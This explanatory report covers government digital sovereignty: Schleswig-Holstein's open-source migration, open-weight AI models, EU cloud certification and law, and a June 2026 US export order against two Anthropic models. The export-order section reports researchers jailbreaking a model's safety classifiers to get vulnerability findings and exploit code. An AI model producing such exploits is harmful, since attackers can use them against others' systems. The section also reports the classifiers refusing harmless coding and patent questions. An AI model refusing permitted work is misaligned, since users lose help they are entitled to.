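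Users were more critical of the migration than the letter was. Neue Richtervereinigung (2025), a judges' association, said that poor preparation was seriously hampering the courts. Judges, who handle urgent requests for arrests and house searches, could not always open their email. The police union spoke of "chaos" in the interior ministry. heise online's *Open source migration* reported that Schrödter eventually apologized to all state employees. The opposition attacked his management but generally supported the change of software, so the failures did not lead to a campaign to bring Microsoft back.

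The state finished its email migration of more than 40,000 mailboxes on October 2, 2025. By December, nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax offices had switched to LibreOffice, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. An SPD politician objected that far fewer than 80% of employees could work with it properly.

The other 20% were mostly waiting on specialist applications, which are programs for a single administrative task. Many of them work only with Microsoft's products. For example, when a caseworker replies to an applicant, the program may take the details from its records and open a letter in Word. The state cannot remove Word until the program's maker adds a connection to LibreOffice, unless one already exists and only needs switching on.

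DigitalHub.SH's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz* lists similar obstacles, including Excel macros, Access databases and heavy use of OneNote, Microsoft's digital notebook. The state's replacement for OneNote lacked some of its functions, and 55 licenses, most of them for the police, stayed in use under exemptions due to end in 2026. The government told parliament that Nextcloud GmbH, the replacement's maker, would add functions as part of its regular product planning, but gave no dates (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive* (2025)). The state still depended on a supplier for new features, although open source now left it free to hire someone else to write them.

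The ministry expected to avoid more than €15 million in license fees in 2026, against €9 million of one-time spending that year. This comparison leaves out the extra work for staff, which is harder to count. Managers assigned to help staff through the change spent more than 16,000 hours on it between January and August 2025, or about ten person-years. The trade union Verdi reported that some offices had to keep the same tables in two programs because they could not yet give up Excel.

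ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (October 2026) reported a study in which about half of state employees rated the switch positively, a year after the email problems. That support is modest, but higher than the complaints of 2025 would have suggested.

Schleswig-Holstein has been much slower to replace Windows. It originally aimed to have 25,000 computers on Linux by the end of 2026, according to Neowin's *25,000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows*. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the State Chancellery, Schrödter's own office, had largely made the change. That is just over 200 people. In November, Euronews' *Schleswig-Holstein* (2026) reported the state's claim to lead Europe in digital sovereignty. The claim is plausible for email and office software, but the Gendarmerie is far ahead in moving to Linux.

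### How far three famous cases go

Other administrations are also switching. Austria's armed forces finished moving to LibreOffice in 2025, four years after deciding to do so (heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail systems converted to open source*). They already ran their own Linux servers, so they had less to replace. The French government has ordered its ministries to move from Windows to Linux, on the Gendarmerie's model, and to replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French service by 2027.

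The German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern announced in July 2026 that it would leave Microsoft, and it eventually wants more than 50,000 employees on open-source systems (Tageblatt's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft* (2026)). The same month, Mehammer's *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft* (2026) reported that Hamburg was trying again to leave Microsoft after an earlier attempt in 2020.

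Schleswig-Holstein's Linux target shows that orders and announcements are weak evidence of actual use. The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) found in *Open source software in public administration* that public offices still used open source inconsistently, and that even far-reaching state and city programs had not made it widespread.

Munich, the Gendarmerie and Schleswig-Holstein are well documented because their unusual outcomes made them famous. These cases are not enough to calculate a success rate, which would require knowing about the offices that switched or gave up without publicity, or looked at the cost and stayed with Microsoft. They also don't show which factor caused an outcome. The Gendarmerie, for example, had steady leadership, its own experts and a gradual timetable, and no comparable force lacked just one of these.

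Even the savings are hard to compare. Schleswig-Holstein's claimed savings work out to about €500 per workplace a year, about twenty times the Gendarmerie's figure for replacing Windows, because the two figures cover different products.

Still, single cases show that a large public body can run on open-source software for nearly two decades, and that a city can finish a migration and then vote to undo it. The most reliable lesson probably comes from Munich and Schleswig-Holstein, which separately found that replacing the main program was easier than dealing with everything other people had built around it.

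### What carries over to models

Schleswig-Holstein has already applied its reasoning to AI. Dataport developed LLMoin, an assistant that helps civil servants draft and summarize documents. An earlier version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran on Microsoft's European servers and was not further trained on administrative data, according to IT-Planungsrat's *Hinweise zur Nachnutzung von LLMoin*.

In April 2026 the state began a trial with 1,000 employees of a version that uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead of OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1. The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT* reported that the German company IONOS was hosting it at first, and that Dataport expected to move it to its own data center that summer.

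A month later, Schrödter made the general case for open source in a talk in Bern. *Open Source* (Schrödter, 2026) described proprietary products as "black boxes" that customers cannot inspect or develop further, and argued that only open source could remove the dependence, not contracts or regulation. GPT-OSS-120B is a good test of this argument because the state can hold the model's weights, but OpenAI trained it.

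Governments have almost the same right to keep running a copy of an open-weight model as they have with open-source software. At four bits per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The main difference is the hardware, since LiMux ran on office PCs while a model of this size needs far more powerful chips.

Changing suppliers may be easier with language models than with office software. A model takes in and returns text, so it has fewer ties to other programs than Word or Excel, at least until an office builds its own software around how one model behaves. BMIMI's *Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, an Austrian government study of language models for public administration, recommends diversity over monoculture.

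Choosing GPT-OSS-120B over GPT-4.1 for LLMoin removed OpenAI's power to withdraw or update the model. But OpenAI developed both models, and its training still determined how GPT-OSS-120B answered by default.

Being able to leave also helps a government bargain. Suppose an alternative costs A a year to run, moving to it costs S once, and the government plans over T years. It saves money by leaving as soon as its current supplier charges more than

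A + S/T

a year. The harder it is to leave, the more the supplier can charge above the price of the alternative. If Schleswig-Holstein's whole migration cost three times its 2026 budget, or €27 million, S/T over ten years would be only €2.7 million a year.

The same reasoning applies to models, except that A must include what a government loses by using a weaker model. The threat to leave is less convincing when the best hosted models are much better than any open-weight model. Governments can also win a lower price this way more easily than a change in the model's values, which the supplier may refuse to make at any price.

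### Source code and weights

Schrödter's "black box" objection is harder to answer by downloading a model. If a mapping program labels Dokdo as Japanese, a programmer can search the source code and data files for the name, find the line that sets the label, change it and see which other parts of the program use the label.

Searching a model's weights for "Dokdo" would find nothing. The model produces its answer by turning the question into numbers and multiplying them by billions of weights, each of which also contributes to answers on unrelated subjects. A developer can change the answer through fine-tuning without finding its cause, but then has to test what else has changed. Holding the weights makes it only somewhat easier to find behavior that someone has deliberately hidden.

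| Task | With source code | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of a wrong output | Trace it through the instructions | Possible only in part, with research tools |
| Correct it | Edit the relevant lines | Train further, or add instructions and filters |
| See what an update changed | Compare the two versions line by line | Compare the answers, since the changed numbers explain little |
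| Rebuild the product | Compile the code, usually in minutes or hours | Repeat the training, if the data and recipe are public |

Open-source code gives governments less of an advantage in daily practice than in principle. Open-Xchange and Dataport repaired Schleswig-Holstein's email, and a good proprietary supplier might have done the same. Serious errors can also go unnoticed in large programs for years. But outsiders can inspect open-source code without the supplier's help, and a government that loses confidence in one company can hire another to make the repair.

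A model's weights are closer to a finished program than to its source code. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training data, together with the software and settings used to turn it into weights, and open-weight releases usually leave out much of this.

The developers of Switzerland's Apertus published their training recipe and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check what text went into the model. But repeating the training costs so much that anyone is unlikely to do it just to correct one answer. Even with all the data, it would be hard to work out which documents produced that answer.

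### Can a government maintain its own version?

A fork is a separately developed copy of a program. Keeping one up to date is hard even with source code, because the original developers keep fixing errors and security holes, and the fork's owners have to merge those fixes with their own changes. Frank's complaint that Munich had to develop everything itself was partly about this burden.

Schleswig-Holstein's chief information officer, Sven Thomsen, told Tonekaboni and Wölbert that the state does not want isolated solutions and always wants to belong to a larger community. When the state pays for an improvement to LibreOffice, as it did for a tool that makes documents more accessible, the result goes into the shared program, where other people help to maintain it.

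Fine-tuning a model also creates a kind of fork, but merging later improvements is much harder than with software. A government might train a low-rank add-on, BA, for a base model with weights W, and the developer might then release a better model with weights W′. If W′ has different dimensions from W, the government cannot add BA to it. If the dimensions match but the developer trained the new model from scratch, BA corrects for patterns that are no longer in the same place and may make the new model worse.

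The add-on may still work if W′ is only a lightly retrained W. Even then, the government gets no warning of where the add-on has stopped working. Source-code merge tools at least flag the lines where two changes overlap, although they miss subtler conflicts.

Governments also cannot easily share the work of maintaining a model. Developers can average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, sometimes with good results, but the behaviors each government wanted may not survive. Two improvements to LibreOffice are much easier to combine and test.

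A government can keep an old model in service, retraining it or adding filters when users find new jailbreaks. To get a better model, it would normally redo its fine-tuning from scratch on a new base model. Many countries can afford this, but it is more like adopting a new model every year or two than maintaining a fork.

Germany's digital ministers have agreed on OpenDocument, the open file format that LibreOffice uses, as the national standard, so that offices can change software without losing their documents. Similarly, a sovereign AI program can keep its training examples and test questions when it replaces a model, and use them to adapt and test the next one. If South Korea had its own tested set of questions about Dokdo, in every language its users speak, it could ask each new base model those questions to find out which answers needed retraining.

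## European disputes over foreign cloud and software suppliers

A government that installs LibreOffice has a copy that nobody can take away, but a cloud supplier runs the program on its own machines and customers use it over the internet, so the supplier can change it or switch it off. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, estimates that three non-European companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

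### Whose orders a supplier has to follow

Suppose a French hospital keeps its records with Microsoft in a data center near Paris. French and EU law apply there, but if Microsoft can retrieve the records, an American court can order it to do so, wherever they are stored, and punish it if it refuses.

In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in Dublin. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not apply to emails stored in Ireland, but Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, cloud providers subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. These providers can include European companies that do enough business in the United States.

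The Act does not let American agencies search European files at will. To get the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act spells out this right only for conflicts with the laws of countries that have a data agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. The Act also does not require providers to decrypt data they cannot read.

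Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court order is not enforceable in itself unless an international agreement supports it. A provider that receives an American order may therefore have to break either American or European law.

American sanctions can stop a supplier from serving a customer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to declare an emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans to do business with named people. The ban applies to American companies and their foreign branches. A European subsidiary is usually a separate company outside the ban, but it may not be able to run a cloud service without its parent's engineers and software. The law exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but this exemption probably doesn't cover a paid office account. Sanctions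 are also subject to constitutional limits. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine ruled on free-speech grounds that the government could not enforce its International Criminal Court sanctions against two American human rights advocates.

### The Criminal Court's prosecutor

President Trump ordered those sanctions on February 6, 2025, after the Court in The Hague issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in The New York Times that the order barred American companies from providing services to the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press, citing Court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that British banks had blocked his accounts (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

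Microsoft told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped serving the Court. This is compatible with the Associated Press report, because the Court was the customer and Khan was one of its users. Microsoft did not say in the statement who disconnected the account.

Microsoft's other explanations are inconsistent. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites the company's claim that the Court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. A Microsoft representative later told a UK parliamentary committee that the Court had turned off the account, "not Microsoft". According to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarizes a report in The Register, the company then apologized for an "inaccuracy"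 and asked Parliament to correct the record. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions and that Microsoft took part in the process.

Satariano and Smialek also reported that Microsoft had since changed its policies. When the United States sanctioned four of the Court's judges in June 2025, the company said it had left their accounts open. Microsoft apparently had some choice about how to respond to sanctions, but the Court could not make that choice itself.

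In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company that the German government owns. openDesk includes Nextcloud and Open-Xchange, which Schleswig-Holstein had also chosen. openDesk protects the Court's documents and email from a repeat of the episode but does not affect the banks.

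### Microsoft France in the Senate

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Public bodies had entrusted the data to Microsoft through the state's central purchasing agency.

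Carniaux answered that he could not guarantee it, but said it had never happened. He explained that Microsoft examines each American request, resists those without a legal basis and asks the authorities to approach the customer directly. If a request is valid, the company has to comply. A colleague testified that Microsoft now kept its European customers' data in the EU.

The answer attracted wide attention, although it only confirmed what the CLOUD Act requires. It shows that the risk exists but doesn't show that it is large. The main evidence on how often such disclosures happen is Microsoft's own reports of few or none, though American courts can order a provider to keep a request secret.

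### Gaia-X and the fight over certification

European governments had been working on the problem for years before these episodes. Germany presented Gaia-X in 2019, and France soon joined. Gaia-X became an association that writes common rules and labels so that customers can compare providers and combine their services, although many people had expected a European rival to Amazon's cloud.

The Gaia-X association admitted Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba as members, but reserved its board for European firms. Foreign members could help make the rules usable across the whole market, but they had reason to resist rules that would exclude them. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in November 2021 and complained that the project was reinforcing the status quo. Gaia-X is still active, and in June 2026 it welcomed the Commission's proposed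 Cloud and AI Development Act, as reported in Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

A more consequential dispute concerned the EU's planned security certificate for cloud services. France wanted the certificate's top level to exclude providers that foreign governments could give orders to, as its own certificate, SecNumCloud, already did. SecNumCloud limits each non-European shareholder to 24% of a provider and all of them together to 39%. A May 2023 draft, ENISA's *EUCS Cloud Services Certification Scheme* (2023), largely adopted the French position by reserving the highest level for providers headquartered in the EU and free of foreign control.

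The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected, partly because they feared losing access to the best services. A draft from March 2024 dropped the headquarters rule and asked providers only to disclose which countries' laws applied to them. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and other European companies then protested the change.

The two sides disagreed about whether a provider's nationality is a security matter. A certificate normally covers things an auditor can test, such as encryption and access controls. An American provider could pass all of those tests and still receive a valid order from American authorities. The Commission has since accepted this point. In its 2026 proposal, it describes certification as unsuited to sovereignty concerns that go beyond technical security, and puts those concerns into a separate law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began work on the certificate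 in 2019, but it had still not been adopted in June 2026.

### The Commission's criteria and its first purchase

In October 2025, without waiting for a law, the Commission made sovereignty a criterion in its own tender for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. It judged bids with a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which has eight objectives, including legal exposure, supply chain and control of operations. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework Explained* describes two scores, an assurance level that checks whether a provider meets set thresholds and a weighted total of the provider's scores on the eight objectives. The weighted total is much like Singh and Sengupta's sovereignty index.

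In a weighted total, a strong score on one objective can make up for a poor one elsewhere. Legal exposure has a weight of 10%, so a provider fully exposed to foreign orders could still score 90 out of 100. The thresholds are meant to prevent this by excluding any bidder that misses the minimum on any objective. The Commission has awarded the contracts to four providers, which shows that some suppliers can meet its criteria, though a tender of €30 million a year is small compared with what European governments spend on cloud services.

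### The proposed Act

On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed to extend a similar approach to the whole public sector. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would create four assurance levels for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what a provider must show at each level.

| Level | Foreign-controlled providers | Main requirements | Check |
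|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Data and infrastructure in the EU, with exceptions at the customer's request | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Allowed, with safeguards | Foreign states cannot access data, interrupt the service or impose their sanctions on it | Independent audit |
| 3 | Only from countries the Commission approves | Staff are EU citizens; support comes from within the EU | Independent audit |
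| 4 | Excluded | No foreign control over how the software develops | Independent audit |

Level 1 mostly concerns where data is located. It does not require providers to prevent CLOUD Act orders or foreign sanctions, so Microsoft's European subsidiary could probably qualify. At level 2, a provider must show that it has prevented both and have a plan for replacing important foreign software if the vendor fails or its government imposes restrictions. Khan's case closely fits the level 2 rule on sanctions, although the Act would not cover the Court because it is neither an EU institution nor a national authority.

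It is unclear how an American company could satisfy level 2. A subsidiary can encrypt data and limit its parent's access, but it cannot exempt the parent from American law. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* suggests that a US provider might have to ring-fence much of its European business, and estimates that around a fifth of public-sector workloads fall at this level. The answer depends largely on whether auditors will accept technical barriers, or even a promise to go to court, as proof that a provider has "prevented" foreign access.

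American providers have almost no way to qualify for level 3. The Commission can approve a foreign country only if that country cannot make providers disrupt a service or follow sanctions that European law does not recognize. Read literally, this condition could also exclude close partners such as Britain and Japan, which have sanctions laws of their own.

Each member state would have a year from the law's entry into force to assess which public activities need level 2 or above. These are activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as defense, justice and energy. Other public bodies would need only level 1. If an assessment requires a change of supplier, the move would have to be completed within 12 months. Munich took seven years to move its desktops, and although cloud services can be easier to move, a large administration might find the deadline hard to meet. Buyers could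 claim an exemption if they find no suitable alternative or the cost is disproportionate.

American industry considers the proposal too strict. Peters (2026) presents the objections of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. By contrast, Eurosmart (2026), which represents Europe's cybersecurity industry, wants level 3 closed to all foreign-controlled providers. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the law to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as an information security risk and sets its legal threshold at public order. The exemptions and the undemanding first level make that prediction plausible. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board twice gave the Act's impact assessment a negative opinion.

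The Act is still a proposal. *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) reported on November 11 that members of the European Parliament backed its aims. A week later, *Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, still listed it as legislation in progress. If adopted, it would not apply until a year after it entered into force.

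### What suppliers offer in reply

American suppliers have responded to these worries with products of their own, including encryption that makes a document unreadable without a secret key kept by the customer. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can store this key outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access to it at any time. If an American court then orders Microsoft to hand over the document, the company can supply only the encrypted text.

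Encryption works well for files in storage but less well for AI. A hosted language model has to calculate with the words themselves, so the text must be readable on the supplier's machines, at least briefly. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by decrypting text only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip also sends the customer a signed report of the program running there. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

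Holding the encryption key does not protect a customer against sanctions. A customer who loses access to the service still has the key but may have no copy of the encrypted data to use it on.

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also promise to challenge any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in violation of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret these promises as an implicit admission that the services are still exposed to American law. A lawsuit could delay or narrow an order, but the company has to obey while the case continues unless a judge suspends the order. In April 2025 Microsoft also committed to keeping backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a court ever forced it to stop providing its services in Europe. Running a cloud from such a backup would take a huge amount of work, and nobody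 has tried it in an emergency.

Partner-operated clouds go further, because a local company owns and runs the machines, using the American supplier's software under license. In France, Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and obtained the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. Google's staff do not operate the service, so an American order to Google should not expose a French ministry's files, and Google could not easily switch the service off. But S3NS needs Google's updates. If the US government banned them, the service would keep running but accumulate security holes, and S3NS would have to maintain a very large program it did not write.

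Some suppliers also sell systems that run in the customer's own building with no connection to the supplier. These protect data and continuity of service even better, but the customer has to install updates by hand and usually gets fewer features.

### Data, continuity and answers

The disputes involve two risks that need different remedies: a supplier may hand over a customer's data or cut off the customer's access. Storing data in Europe does not by itself solve either problem. Encryption could have kept Khan's old messages from American investigators, but it would not have kept the mailbox open. A backup account with another provider would have kept Khan in contact with colleagues, but it would not have stopped Microsoft from handing over the old messages.

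The US government can use the CLOUD Act to force a supplier to disclose data, and sanctions to force it to stop a service, but neither lets Washington dictate how a model answers. Controlling those answers is a third problem for a sovereign AI program. A government could block every American order and still have a chatbot whose answers contradict its position on a border dispute.

| Arrangement | Foreign access to data | Interruption | Model's answers |
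|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model on European servers | Possible | Possible | Supplier decides |
| Same, with customer-held keys | Harder for stored data | Possible | Supplier decides |
| Proprietary model in a partner-operated cloud | Much harder | Unlikely at first; updates may stop | Supplier decides; partner may add instructions |
| Open-weight model on a rented American cloud | Possible | Possible, but the government can move its copy | Government can retrain |
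| Open-weight model on the government's own machines | Only through a security breach | Supplier cannot stop the copy | Government can retrain |

The fourth row shows most clearly that the problems are separate. A ministry that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on rented American machines has more influence over the answers, but less protection for its data, than one that keeps a proprietary model in a French partner's cloud.

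European rules have so far dealt with the first two problems. None of the criteria for the proposed Act's four levels concerns what a model answers or which requests it refuses. Auditors may ask for a model's documentation, but they would use it to check that customer data does not leave the EU or train a foreign company's AI. The Commission notes that the EU AI Act, which covers the safety of AI systems, does not deal with sovereignty.

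Level 4 is the most relevant to model behavior because it bars foreign companies from controlling the "design, development, maintenance, and evolution" of a service's software. If "software" includes language models, it is unclear whether a downloaded copy of Llama would qualify. Meta cannot alter the copy, but it designed the model and decides whether to release another version. The criteria also omit hardware, so a service could reach the highest level of European sovereignty while running entirely on NVIDIA chips.

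## The June 2026 order that took two American models offline

On June 12, 2026, nine days after the European Commission proposed its cloud law, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two language models without a license. The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were the newest from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, with stricter filters.

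### Access before the order

Anthropic had been limiting access to its most capable models since April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company reported the preview, working on its own, had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Such a model can help attackers, but also defenders who want to repair their software first. The EU got access about two months after a small group of American organizations, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The staged release left European defenders behind American ones even though no export control applied to the model at the time.

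On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are AI filters that block requests resembling hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

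Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around these safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, though it had an obvious interest in that result. The government's evidence is harder to judge because, according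 to Anthropic, officials had presented it only verbally when they issued the order.

The government's motive is also uncertain. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk. AI Frontiers considers it plausible that officials wanted to stop Americans from using Fable too, and used export law because it was available. If so, being a close ally of the United States would have offered little protection, since the order would not have been aimed at foreigners in particular.

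### From the order to the return

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company took both models offline within hours. Businesses that used them through a cloud platform lost access at the same time, because Anthropic, not the platform, had to comply. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

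In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter offered no exemption for Fable. The organizations that regained access to Mythos were American and operate or defend critical infrastructure.

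Lutnick wrote again on June 30 to say that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still working with the government to give Mythos 5 to more partners, including international ones. Lifting the order therefore did not immediately give foreign cyber defenders Mythos 5, the more capable version.

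### How export law reached a hosted model

Export controls require companies to get a license before they send certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department normally makes these rules through a public process, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is how the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees.

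According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Separate regulations allow the government to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

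Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was also new. The Biden administration issued a rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it, and Fable's users never received its weights anyway. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

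Rozenshtein sees a possible way around this problem. A model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. But that would justify shutting out all foreign users only if the model's filters could not reliably block those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls while the case was still pending, so the order ended without a final ruling on whether it was legal.

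OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners. According to the law firm Steptoe, the most capable version was limited to about 20 organizations, all approved by the White House. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system in which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before a release. The order did not authorize mandatory licensing, as Compliance Week points out, but by the end of the month the government had still restricted new models from two leading American developers.

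### What foreign users lost

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Nolan names no hospital and gives no example of harm to a patient or service. Fable had been public for only three days, so users had little time to become dependent on it.

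Some automated systems were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company whose software switches automatically to a supplier's newest model may depend on that model without having chosen it. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses using the models in their regular operations had to stop mid-task, and that government users in allied countries also lost access, usually with no remedy under their contracts. They do not estimate the cost.

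A week into the outage, AI Frontiers argued that the short-term damage to Europe would be limited. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and had comparable abilities, and open models were only months behind. Public offices also depended less on American language models than on American cloud services. The evidence supports that view for ordinary office work, but less so for cyber defense, where the most capable models matter more.

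### Europe's response

The European Commission objected to the order's treatment of allies. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen added that Europe was "not a security risk" and wanted to cooperate on powerful models (The Star (2026), *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

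France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. But he also wanted access to them, and on June 17 he led talks with other G7 leaders and technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on using the most advanced models through trusted partners (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)).

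Others drew different conclusions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, said Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were inadequate. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, favored smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race.

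Some developers saw a sales opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as a model any business could download and run on its own machines. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised one with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call all three announcements responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but a developer cannot train a large model in a day or two, so the first two projects must have begun before the order.

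### Rules since June

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, but it does not specify when the government may cut off a hosted model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there that meet reporting requirements. Singapore and Thailand have national model projects, so the rule could affect their plans.

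U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models. Lieu complained that in June the government had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. A law with milder options might spare foreign users another total outage, but it would also make cutting them off a normal power of government.

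Anthropic made most of its June promises to the US government. It agreed to give American officials early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power and staff for joint research. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski were still urging allied governments to negotiate standing assurances, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

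### The model that came back

The service that foreign users got back was slightly different. Anthropic had worked with the US government on a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier stops a request, Fable notifies the user and passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

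A lawyer writing for Steptoe said that Fable seemed "even touchier than before". It had already balked at ordinary patent questions because they involved pharmaceutical products. This is one person's impression, and the new classifier may not be the cause, since Anthropic designed it to stop hacking.

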